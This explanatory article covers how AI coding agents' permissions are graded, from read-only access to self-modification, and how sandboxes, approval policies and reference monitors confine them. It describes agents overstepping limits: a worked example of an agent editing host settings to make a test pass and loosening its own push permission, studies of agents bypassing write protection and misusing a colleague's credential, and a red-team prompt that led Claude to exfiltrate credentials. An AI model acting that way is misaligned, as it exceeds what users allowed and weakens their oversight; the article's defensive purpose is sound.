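# What AI agents are allowed to change: read-only access, sandboxed writes, host files, production systems and their own code

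## What can an AI agent change, and how are its permissions graded?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, with some freedom to choose the steps. Most agents that run on a person's own computer today are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, which read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, an agent's mistake can directly delete a folder or take down a website. The companies that build agents therefore limit what an agent may change, in grades that range from read-only access to permission to change the settings and code that determine how the agent itself behaves.

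### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request with instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this directory". The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can take hundreds of rounds.

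In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model requests the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the harness runs it and passes the text back. Some rounds later, the model replies to the user that it has added the diagram, but the more important output is the changed file on disk.

The command in the example goes through the shell, a text interface for giving commands to an operating system. Harnesses also have built-in tools for common jobs such as reading, writing and searching files. The harness's own code does that work, so it can check each file's location first. But a shell command starts another program, and the harness does not control what that program does.

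What an agent can change depends on the account it runs under. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a local agent operates with its user's privileges. Operating systems mostly grant access by account, so the agent can open, alter or delete whatever the user can, and it can use any passwords or access keys it finds in the user's files. The University of Vermont warns in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so an approved command can reach protected university data or authentication keys. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, two restricted shell commands by default, three left the restriction for the user to switch on, and one had no such restriction.

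### Five permission tiers

A mutation is any lasting change to the state of a system: its files, databases, settings, code repositories or running services. Products already separate commands that can cause mutations from those that only read. Anthropic says that Claude Code, in Manual mode, runs a set of read-only commands without asking and stops before commands that can modify the system. The program's name alone doesn't show whether a command is read-only. Git, which most developers use to track versions of a project, can report what has changed, but it can also destroy work. Under the strictest approval setting described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex automatically runs only known-safe read operations and needs approval for destructive Git operations.

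The table below sorts the changes an agent can make into five permission tiers. The tiers are a synthesis, and products offer parts of the scheme under their own names. None of the products described here has five settings that match it.

| Tier | What the agent can alter | Whom a mistake affects | Can someone undo it? | Does it outlive the session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing | Whoever owns the data it reads | There is no change to undo, but nobody can take back a leaked secret | No change does; a leak does |
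| Sandboxed write | Files in the workspace (the directory, usually one project, where the agent works) and temporary directories | The user and that project | Usually, if version control holds a copy; unsaved work may be lost | Yes, unless the sandbox is disposable |
| Host write | Any file the user's account can write: personal settings, documents, other projects | The user and other programs on the machine | Often only from backups | Yes |
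| Production write | Live services and data on which customers or colleagues depend | People who never dealt with the agent | Code often; deleted data and real-world consequences often not | Yes, and away from the user's machine |
| Self-modification | Whatever determines the agent's later behaviour: settings, memory, skills, source code or model weights | Everyone whom its later work touches | The old file, yes; actions taken in the meantime, perhaps not | Yes, and it shapes the sessions that follow |

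Some evidence supports the column on undoing. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Among the reports with a known outcome, 31% involved damage that was easy to repair, for instance by restoring an earlier version with Git. Another 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. The remaining 40% involved permanent data loss, which was total in 23% of these reports and partial in 17%. People probably report disasters more readily than small slips, so the 40% figure probably overstates how often ordinary mistakes are permanent. The cases do suggest that recovery depends heavily on whether anyone had saved a copy beforehand.

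OpenAI's *Sandbox* shows how one product divides the same ground. Codex has three common sandbox modes:

- `read-only`: Codex can inspect files, but it needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- `workspace-write`: Codex can also edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there. This is the default for local work.
- `danger-full-access`: Codex runs with no limits on files or network.

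The two narrower modes closely match the two lowest tiers. Full access covers the remaining tiers, because without the limits an agent can reach whatever the user's account and stored credentials can reach. On a student's laptop, that may mean the student's own documents, but on the laptop of an engineer who keeps the keys to a company database, it means production write. Codex has no separate mode for self-modification either. It relies on protected paths, which are locations inside a writable area that the agent still needs approval to change. In `workspace-write`, these are the project's `.git` directory, which holds its version history, and the `.agents` and `.codex` directories, which hold configuration for agents.

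### One bug, five tiers

A small repair can pass through every tier. Suppose an online shop's software reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, but its British customers mean 3 April, and the owner asks an agent to fix this.

The agent first searches the code for the function that interprets dates and reads its tests, which requires only read access. It then rewrites the function in the workspace and adds a test, both of which are sandboxed writes. If the rewrite is bad, the owner can restore the last version from Git.

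The new test then fails because the computer's regional settings put the month before the day. The right fix would be to make the test independent of those settings, but the agent instead edits a settings file in the owner's home directory, and the test passes. This is a host write. Any other program that uses the same setting, including programs unrelated to the shop, may now read or display dates differently. The owner might notice the change weeks later in a spreadsheet and have no reason to connect it with the repair.

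The agent now pushes (uploads) its work to the shared copy of the code, and it chooses the branch that the live shop runs from. The new function then starts handling real orders. If it has a fault, the owner can restore the old code in minutes, but this will not correct the delivery dates already in the database or bring back parcels that have left the warehouse.

The harness had asked the owner for permission before the push because a line in its settings file required it to. The sample Claude Code configuration in UT Austin's course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, has a similar line, which puts `git push` on a list of commands that always require permission. To save time on the next task, the agent moves the line in the harness's settings file from the "ask" list to the "allow" list. This changes neither the date function nor the shop, but every later session can now push to the live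 branch without asking the owner, even on tasks that have nothing to do with dates.

Several of these changes are edits to a text file, and they belong in different tiers because different programs read the file afterwards. The tiers rank changes by their consequences, and an agent can reach a higher tier without passing through the lower ones. UT Austin lists three places where a user's Claude Code rules live, one in the home directory and two inside the project, so an agent that can write only to the project might still change its own permission rules unless something protects those files. Anthropic warns that if a sandboxed Claude Code session can write to the product's configuration, it can leave behind permission rules, or commands that run automatically, and these take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. An agent with network access and the right credential could also alter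 a production database without writing a file on the user's machine.

### What it can touch, and when it must ask

A permission system has to settle what the agent can touch and when it must ask, as UT Austin puts it. The boundary on what the agent can touch is usually a sandbox, which limits what a process can read, write or reach. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces that limit from outside the model. The approval policy sets when the agent must stop and get a decision from a person or a reviewing model. Codex keeps the two in separate settings, with three sandbox modes and three common approval policies: `untrusted` (ask before any command outside a trusted set), `on-request` (work freely inside the sandbox and ask before leaving it) and `never`.

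The agent fixing the date bug is running in `workspace-write` with approvals set to `never`. If its owner tightens only the approval policy, to `untrusted`, Codex stops for approval before commands it would previously have run without asking, but the sandbox mode and the directories it can write to stay the same. If she instead leaves approvals at `never` and tightens only the sandbox mode, to `read-only`, the agent can no longer repair the function, and she still sees no prompts. OpenAI confirms that users can turn off approval prompts in any sandbox mode.

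In practice, the two settings affect each other. Under `on-request`, a smaller sandbox produces more prompts because more of the task lies outside it, even though the rule for asking is the same. An approval can also let an action past the sandbox boundary, so the sandbox is a hard limit only until someone grants an exception.

Neither control can replace the other. If approvals are the only control, a person who accepts a harmless-looking command gives it access to everything her account can reach. A boundary alone lets the agent do anything to the material inside, and Zhong and colleagues observe that a sandbox cannot prevent misuse of files that remain accessible within it. In the date example, a perfect sandbox around the workspace would not stop the agent from ruining the shop's code.

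Other products distinguish less clearly than Codex between what an agent can do and when it must ask. Claude Code's permission rules partly cover both, since they can make the agent ask or block one of its tools outright. UT Austin's slides stress that these rules govern the tool call but do not constrain a program once a shell command has started it. Claude Code also needs its sandbox to constrain that program.

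*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a similar division between an agent's autonomy, the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement, and its agency, which depends on the tools it has. An agent that can use only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. These levels grade only how much an agent must consult its user, so a high level is compatible with any of the five permission tiers.

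### Older ideas behind the controls

Most of the principles here date from the 1970s, when many users often shared one computer and its owners could not trust every program on it.

The best-known principle is least privilege. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, proposed that every program and every user should operate with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, but also to leave fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. An agent repairing a date function needs only one project directory and perhaps a test program, so running it with its user's full account plainly breaches the principle. But nobody knows the least set in advance, because an agent picks its steps as it goes, unlike a conventional program with a fixed job, and some legitimate steps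 turn out to need files outside the project directory. Whoever sets the boundary therefore has to guess, and may either block necessary work or grant more access than the job requires.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed. `workspace-write` follows this advice for writing by listing the directories an agent can write to and blocking writes everywhere else on the disk.

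Another passage in their paper applies to the top of the ladder. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file, they wrote, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the rule for that file, whether O'Hara can change the rule about who may change that rule, and so on. The same reasoning applies to the shop's agent. Its permission file forbids it to push to the live branch without asking, but the agent can write to that file, so it could remove the restriction and then push.

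The standard remedy, the reference monitor, is older still. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, proposed it for computers on which a malicious person might have a legitimate account. A reference monitor checks every attempt by any program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking.

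1. It must be tamper-proof. If the programs under its control can alter it, its checks are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the other two conditions itself.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works in every case.

These requirements are demanding. Anderson applied them to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check while the operating system was acting on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it.

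Current controls on agents meet the same standard to different degrees. An instruction in the prompt, such as "do not touch the home directory", fails because nothing forces a check against it before each action. A second model that reviews the agent's requests comes closer, but in Codex the reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, and nobody can analyse a large language model thoroughly enough to guarantee its verdicts. The operating system's sandbox comes closest, although the system that enforces it is much larger than Anderson's third condition would allow. Codex's protected paths are meant to meet the tamper-proofing condition by keeping the agent from rewriting the configuration that governs it.

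Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described how a program can leak data even when access control works perfectly. A customer runs someone else's program, the service, on her own data, and the service can access only what she gave it. The service could still leak the data to its owner by writing it to a file the owner can read or encoding it in the bill for its work. It could also vary the load it places on the computer, so that another program can read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, meaning one that was never intended to carry information.

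Total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program, would be sufficient, but Lampson judged it impractical. He instead proposed a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined if the customer does not trust it. This rule matters for agents because they constantly call other programs. Codex follows it for its shell, since the Git commands, package installers and test programs it starts all inherit the sandbox. The sandbox does not cover MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra tools, and Bolin notes that these have to enforce their own guardrails. Claude Code's built-in shell sandbox has the same gap, which a user can close by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

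Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next, since it could otherwise store what it learned and leak it later. An agent that saves notes between sessions does not meet that requirement. He also pointed out that a service that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign. An agent without write access can therefore still do harm by leaking data, and its user is less likely to notice a leak than a badly done job.

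## What harm can a read-only agent still do?

A read-only agent can't delete a folder or take down a website, but people use the term for three arrangements that differ greatly in strength. The user may tell the agent not to change anything. The harness may give the agent only tools for reading, or block edits until the user approves a plan. Or the operating system or a database may block writes. Only this third arrangement also restricts programs that the agent starts. Even if it blocks every write, the agent can still leak what it reads.

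### Three ways to enforce read-only access

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks the agent only why the dates are wrong and tells it to change nothing. Nothing enforces this instruction, but such instructions can make agents less likely to overstep. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of harmless tasks with identical prompts, except that one prompt in each pair stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and 0.0% with it.

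Instructions are less dependable in everyday projects, where they are usually kept in a context file that the harness loads at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared such files with 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made in 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. This is only indirect evidence about a ban on writing, because context files mostly contain guidance on building and structuring code.

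*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) came closer to testing such a ban. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off midway and had another model continue it by playing the user and inventing the results of tool calls. In one scenario the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, so a careful agent would only have read. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 treated the questions as instructions to act about twice as often as the next of the three models. In another scenario, a file that the agent needed to edit was write-protected, and all three models sometimes bypassed the protection. After Lim and Neo added a written prohibition to the project's context file, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did so, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did. A user therefore can't tell from an instruction's wording how reliably an agent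 will follow it.

A harness sets a firmer limit than instructions do because ordinary code enforces the limit. Anthropic says that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. A permission rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context, so the model can't call it. An agent with only built-in tools for reading and searching files would actually be read-only.

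Most investigations also need the shell, where the harness has less control. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan, but the agent can still run shell commands to explore. A reviewing model checks these commands if one is available. Otherwise, the user must approve any command outside a built-in read-only set. Starting the session with the option to bypass permissions removes the block on edits and nearly all of these checks.

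If the agent runs the shop's tests to see the date error, the harness can't control what the test program writes or which other programs it starts. All of these programs still have to go through the operating system to write to the disk, so the operating system can block their writes. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says the tool's boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

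A database can enforce read-only access to its own contents. If the agent's database account only has permission to read data, the server refuses an update from any program that logs in with that account. But this doesn't protect files on the agent's machine, so an agent with read-only database access may still have full write access elsewhere.

A read-only permission restricts an agent only if the agent can't change it. An agent running under the account that owns a file can remove an ordinary read-only flag from it. Codex's `read-only` sandbox mode is stronger, and it allows no exceptions when approvals are set to `never`. OpenAI suggests this combination for unattended automated jobs.

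### Commands that only appear to read

The read-only commands that Claude Code runs without asking include `ls`, which lists files, `cat`, which prints them, and the read-only forms of Git. Several of these commands can do more than read, so Anthropic has had to add many exceptions:

- `find` searches for files, but some of its options delete the files or run another program on them.
- Git can run hooks, which are scripts attached to a repository. Claude Code therefore asks before it moves to a different directory and runs Git there.
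- `ps` lists running programs, but it can also print their environment variables, where programs often keep passwords.
- On Windows, a command that reads from a network path can send the user's credentials to the computer named in the path.

One line can also contain several commands. OpenAI's example is an ordinary Git command followed by one that deletes everything on the disk. Codex splits simple chains like this and applies its rules to each command separately.

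Codex's `untrusted` approval policy, which lets only known-safe reads run automatically, also checks a command's options. Git's command for showing changes normally only reads, but one option makes it write the output to a file, and another overrides Git's configuration, which can make Git start a different program. OpenAI requires approval for both kinds of option.

Running a project's code can also change files, even if the agent only wants to see what the code does. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which some tasks ask an agent to run or test one function without making unnecessary changes. To count unrequested file changes, the researchers had to filter out the cache files that running code leaves behind. Running code also modified other files by accident, including text files, so they inspected these cases by hand to decide whether the agent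 had intended the change. A strict read-only sandbox would block all such writes, but some programs would then fail, and the agent would have to work without running them or use a disposable copy of the project.

Do and colleagues argue that better prompting would not fix the unwanted changes they observed, because the agents were misusing their tools rather than lacking knowledge. Their remedy reduced misbehaviour by 52% in one harness and 32% in another. The remedy combined new tools with written guidelines, so the result does not show how much either would achieve alone.

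A read-only sandbox doesn't stop an agent from making changes on someone else's computer. A web request can do whatever the server is programmed to do, so opening a link can confirm an order or cancel a subscription, even though by convention an ordinary page request only retrieves the page. For connected apps and tools, Codex relies partly on how each tool's actions are labeled. It always requires approval for an action labeled destructive, even if the action is also labeled read-only, but this check can't catch side effects missing from the labels.

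Some remote commands read data without changing anything. The sample rules in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* let the agent view proposed code changes on GitHub without approval. They also let it fetch status information and logs from Kubernetes, a system that runs services across many machines. But a service's logs may contain customers' names, or a password that a program printed by mistake.

### Disclosure

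Disclosure is the main harm an agent can still do when it can't write, and its owner can't fully undo it. Leaked medical records can't be cancelled and reissued the way a leaked key can, and even replacing a key doesn't make anyone forget what they read while the old one worked.

A read-only agent discloses some data in normal operation. The harness sends the text of every file the agent reads to the model, which usually runs on its provider's servers. Qu and colleagues count an unauthorised read of a sensitive location, such as the directory that holds login keys, as overreach even if the agent changes nothing. The 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected also include leaks.

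An agent that can read a credential may also be able to use it to make changes elsewhere. Lim and Neo tested a scenario in which an agent was uploading code when its own credential failed, and a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent misused the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a controlled security exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt. The researcher had designed the prompt to cause a leak, so the result doesn't show how often Claude leaks credentials in general.

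A ban on writing files would have made no difference in this test. Anthropic concludes that when the instructions come from the user, as they did here, only limits in the agent's environment work: network controls that stop the data from leaving, and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of reach. It explains that the defences in its models depend on what the user appears to want, and that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

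A read-only agent with open network access can send what it reads to anyone on the internet, whereas without that access the material normally goes no further than the user and the model's provider. Outsiders can also reach the agent, because a web page may contain instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's, an attack known as prompt injection. The attacker can use those instructions to have the agent send them secrets. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, cites a ChatGPT vulnerability that leaked users' Gmail data from OpenAI's own cloud without anyone clicking on anything.

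Codex keeps network access off by default. Its web search normally returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which reduces the agent's exposure to planted instructions. Allowing access to only a few trusted sites also helps, but Anthropic learned from an outside report that files could leave Cowork, its agent for office work, through a site the product needed to function.

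### Limits on what the agent can read

The other defence is to keep secrets where the agent can't read them. By default, Claude Code's shell sandbox confines writes to the working directory but lets commands read almost the entire computer, including the usual locations of cloud credentials and login keys. The user has to block those locations. Anthropic gives a sample configuration that blocks the whole home directory and reopens only the current project. This is safer than listing known secrets one by one, since it also covers a password file the user has forgotten about.

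She also has to control both routes to a file. The sandbox restricts shell commands and the programs they start, while Claude Code's built-in reading tool follows separate permission rules. The University of Vermont warns that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. Unless the sandbox is also on, a script can still open a file that the permission rules block.

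Some products keep credentials away from the agent. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine and leaves the user's credentials in the host computer's password store. As Anthropic points out, credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the user, the model or an attacker is at fault.

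This works well for keys, which an agent can often do without, but it can't protect the data the agent needs for its task. An agent that looks for billing errors has to read the bills, so limits on where it can send them matter more.

### The case for read-only agents

Even with these risks, a read-only agent is much easier to deploy. Anthropic says companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access "far more broadly" than one that writes to production. This is an engineering judgement, and Anthropic gives no figures for it. DAPLab gives the example of a tax agent. If the agent only retrieves financial records and estimates revenue, its mistakes are wrong answers, but they can lead to penalties and lawsuits if it also overwrites earlier filings and submits new ones.

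*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines reported safety failures in coding agents. Requests to fix bugs led to 125 violations of constraints or instructions and 77 destructive operations, and setup and configuration led to 90 violations and 65 destructive operations. Read-only analysis and tasks that only generated new material led to a negligible number of either. These are counts of reports rather than failure rates, so they depend on how often people ask for each kind of work. They probably also leave out many leaks that nobody noticed.

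When an agent has read-only access, someone else has to carry out the work. DAPLab's reporting agent leaves the corrections and the filing to a person, and much of the benefit of automation is the time and labour saved on those steps. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells these agents, but it is true that the more an agent can do competently, the more its user loses by restricting it to advice.

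The agent's advice can cause damage too. If the shop's owner pastes in a command the agent recommended, the command runs with her full privileges, outside any sandbox that confined the agent.

OpenAI bases its recommended setting for Codex on whether the user could undo a mistake. It recommends `read-only` when Codex starts in a folder without version control, but if the folder has version control, it recommends letting the agent write to the workspace and ask before going further.

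## How does a sandbox confine an agent's writes?

Once a program has started, the harness can't control it, so a sandbox relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system. To write a file, a program makes a system call, a request to the kernel, which either carries it out or returns an error.

Normally the kernel checks only whether the user's account may write to the file. A sandbox either makes this check stricter or has another kernel perform it. The table lists the four main kinds of sandbox, from weakest to strongest isolation.

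| Kind of sandbox | What decides on a write | What it shares with the host | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, with extra rules | The kernel, the installed programs and usually most readable files | Almost no speed, but some tools fail |
| Container | The host's kernel, within a separate file system | The kernel and any mounted folders | Setting up and maintaining the container |
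| Container with gVisor | A kernel-like program that runs in front of the host's kernel | Mounted folders and a limited set of calls to the host's kernel | Slower system calls, and some programs don't work |
| Virtual machine | The virtual machine's own kernel | The hardware and any mounted folders | Start-up time, memory and the most set-up work |

The order describes how hard it is to break out. What an agent can damage without breaking out depends on what the user shares with it. A virtual machine with the whole home directory mounted protects the user's documents less than a process sandbox limited to one project.

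### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs a command on the user's own kernel with additional restrictions. On a Mac, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS. Codex starts each command through `sandbox-exec` with a profile, a list of rules for the chosen sandbox mode. The kernel enforces these rules as the command runs.

A profile has to cover more than files. *Sandboxing*, the guide to the agent in the Zed code editor, explains that the editor also limits which macOS background services a command can contact. Some of those services can start programs outside the sandbox, and others give access to the clipboard or the microphone.

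Sandboxes on Linux combine several kernel features. Bubblewrap (`bwrap`) is a small program that gives a command its own view of the disk. It uses namespaces, a kernel feature that lets a group of processes see different files or network connections from the rest of the machine. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) shows the central part of the `bwrap` command that Codex builds. One option makes the whole disk read-only, and the next then makes the workspace writable.

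Bubblewrap controls which files a command can write, and seccomp controls which system calls it can make. Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks Unix-domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. Without this filter, a confined command might get an unconfined program to act on its behalf. Codex uses Bubblewrap and seccomp together by default.

Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a process restrict itself. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, says any process can do this, even one without administrator rights. Each Landlock rule ties particular rights, such as opening a file or creating a directory, to one part of the directory tree. The rules add to the system's existing access controls, so they can take rights away but never grant new ones. In November 2025, Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access, according to Willison (2025), in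 *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*.

Windows had no ready equivalent that suited OpenAI, so the company designed its own sandbox for Codex. One candidate had been Windows' integrity levels, which rank processes by how far the system trusts them. But OpenAI would have had to mark the workspace as low-integrity, which would have let every low-integrity process on the machine write there, not just Codex. Claude Code's sandbox works on Windows only inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. Without WSL2, Claude Code runs commands on Windows unsandboxed.

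Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the overhead of a process sandbox as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. Writing the rules is harder. The documentation for gVisor, a competing approach, says that it can be extremely difficult to define a reliable policy for arbitrary, previously unknown programs. Coding agents run such programs, so the products use broad rules about directories and network access instead of a policy tailored to each program, even though a few legitimate tools won't run.

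The platforms also differ in when they apply their rules. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the open-source package behind Claude Code's sandbox, blocks writes to certain sensitive files inside the project. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, so the block covers files that appear during the session. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that on Linux the standalone runtime builds its list of blocked files once at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository the agent creates later. Anthropic advises users to review anything a Linux session created.

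### One test run, from request to error

Suppose the agent fixing the online shop's date function runs the project's tests on Linux. One test saves a report in the workspace and then changes a regional setting in the owner's home directory.

1. The model returns a tool call with the command `pytest`, which runs the tests of a Python project. The approval policy lets the agent work freely inside the sandbox, so the harness doesn't ask the owner.
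2. The harness starts Bubblewrap and passes it the location of the workspace. Bubblewrap sets up a view of the disk in which only the workspace and a temporary directory are writable, and starts `pytest` inside that view.
3. The test makes a system call to open `dates-report.txt` in the workspace for writing. The kernel finds that the file lies in a writable area and that the account has permission, so it opens the file, and the test saves its report.
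4. The test makes another system call to open the settings file in the home directory. The owner's account may write to this file, so outside the sandbox the call would succeed. Here the file lies in a read-only area, and the kernel returns an error.
5. Python reports `OSError: [Errno 30] Read-only file system`, followed by the file's location. `pytest` marks the test as failed and exits with a code that signals failure.
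6. The harness collects the output and the exit code, adds them to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.

The model receives the same error message that a programmer would see in a terminal. On a Mac, Seatbelt would make the decision in step 4, and the message would be "Operation not permitted". According to *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex itself also analyses the exit code and error text after a sandboxed command.

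The agent might now make the test independent of the setting, which was the right fix. It might also ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox, in which case the approval policy determines who decides. If the test's own code catches the error and carries on, the model may never see the message. It would see only a wrong date and might look for the fault in the wrong place.

The restrictions also apply to everything that `pytest` starts. If a test launches a shell script that runs `cp` to copy a file into the home directory, `cp` gets the same error, because on Linux a new process starts in its parent process's namespaces. Landlock also lets processes restrict themselves "and their future children" (*landlock(7)*, linuxmanpag.es). A permission rule in the harness doesn't cover the script or `cp`, because it checks only the text `pytest`, which mentions neither.

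However, a process passes its sandbox restrictions only to the processes it starts. Docker, the most common program for running containers, has a command that sends requests to a background service already running outside the sandbox, which carries them out. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command with access to the socket that receives these requests effectively has access to the host. This is one reason to block sockets as well as file writes.

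### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container gives a group of programs its own file system, list of processes and network settings. It can hold the whole harness, including the file tools and MCP servers that Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't cover. The project's development tools usually all have to be installed in the container, and Anthropic rates the set-up effort as medium or higher.

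In a container that mounts only the workspace, the same test could change the setting without an error, because the container has its own home directory. The owner's settings file would stay the same, and the changed file would disappear with the container. The agent might then report that the tests pass, even though they depend on a setting that the owner's machine doesn't have.

Putting the whole harness inside the sandbox also puts its credentials there. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI recommends this arrangement only for trusted projects.

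An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, as a process sandbox does. The hosting company Northflank points out that if a program in one container exploits a flaw in that kernel, it can affect the host and everything else on it. This risk matters most to a company that runs code for many customers on one machine.

gVisor reduces that risk by keeping the contained program away from the host's kernel. Its main component, the Sentry, intercepts the program's system calls and handles them itself. To the program the Sentry acts as the kernel, while to the host it is an ordinary program that makes only a limited set of calls, as gVisor's introduction to its security explains. An attacker who knows of a flaw in the Linux kernel therefore has fewer ways to reach it.

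The Sentry can't open files on the host. gVisor (2019) describes a separate process, the Gofer, which can access files but not the network. In the test run, the Sentry would receive the request to open the report, and the Gofer would provide the file. An attacker who took over the Gofer would still have no network connection. The extra steps slow programs down, especially those that make many system calls, such as a build that opens thousands of small files.

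A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates it from the host. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine's kernel would still be confined by the hypervisor, and on the host it could change only the folders that the user had shared. Anthropic rates this as the strongest separation and the most work to set up.

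All of these rankings depend on someone installing security updates. Vaughan (2026) summarises a study of five sandbox products and the engines they run on. gVisor's developers tended to release fixes 165 to 458 days before the flaws received a public identifier, but some products were very slow to pass on updates to their engines. The self-hosted version of e2b had kept the same engine version for 399 days, and Arrakis had done so for at least 471. Users of such products can be exposed to flaws that the engine's developers fixed more than a year ago.

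### Three designs at Anthropic and one at OpenAI

Anthropic described in May 2026 how it confines Claude in three products. Each uses a different kind of sandbox.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's file system lasts for one session, and no code runs on the user's machine. The agent can therefore do very little damage to the user, but it can't work on the files on the user's computer or keep a project there between sessions. The sandbox is mainly meant to protect Anthropic's servers from the code and customers from one another.

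Claude Code has to work on the developer's own machine, so Anthropic gave it a process sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox confines writes and blocks network addresses that the user hasn't allowed. The user has to switch it on. Anthropic reports that it cut permission prompts by 84%. Its weak point is the process that decides whether to apply it, which runs outside the sandbox. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox.

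Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic judged that developers can usually assess a shell command but office workers often can't, so it wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on users approving or rejecting commands. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and can access only two folders on the host: the one the user selected and Claude's configuration folder. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms run outside that kernel, so they would still work even if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

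Cowork can mount a folder in three modes:

- **Read-only:** the agent can open the files but not change them.
- **Read-write:** the agent can create, change and delete files.
- **Read-write-no-delete:** the agent can create and change files but not delete them.

The third mode suits a folder of invoices that the agent should add to. It prevents one common kind of accident, but an agent that can change a document can still overwrite everything in it, so the user still needs a backup.

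A mounted folder can contain a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, so a path that looks as if it stays inside the folder may lead out of it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to follow links first and then check the resulting location. On Linux, Zed also keeps hold of the file or directory that the user approved, so that nobody can redirect the path to something else after the check.

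In Cowork's first version, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside could grant an exception. But whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working entirely. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left code execution inside, so that Claude can still respond and help find the fault. Anthropic says this had minimal impact on security because the machine still restricts the files and network that the agent's code can reach. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some need to work with programs there. Those servers now have the same access as any other software the user installs.

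OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs in containers on OpenAI's servers and splits each task into two phases. The set-up phase has the user's secrets and can use the network to download the packages the project needs. The agent phase has no secrets and, by default, no network access.

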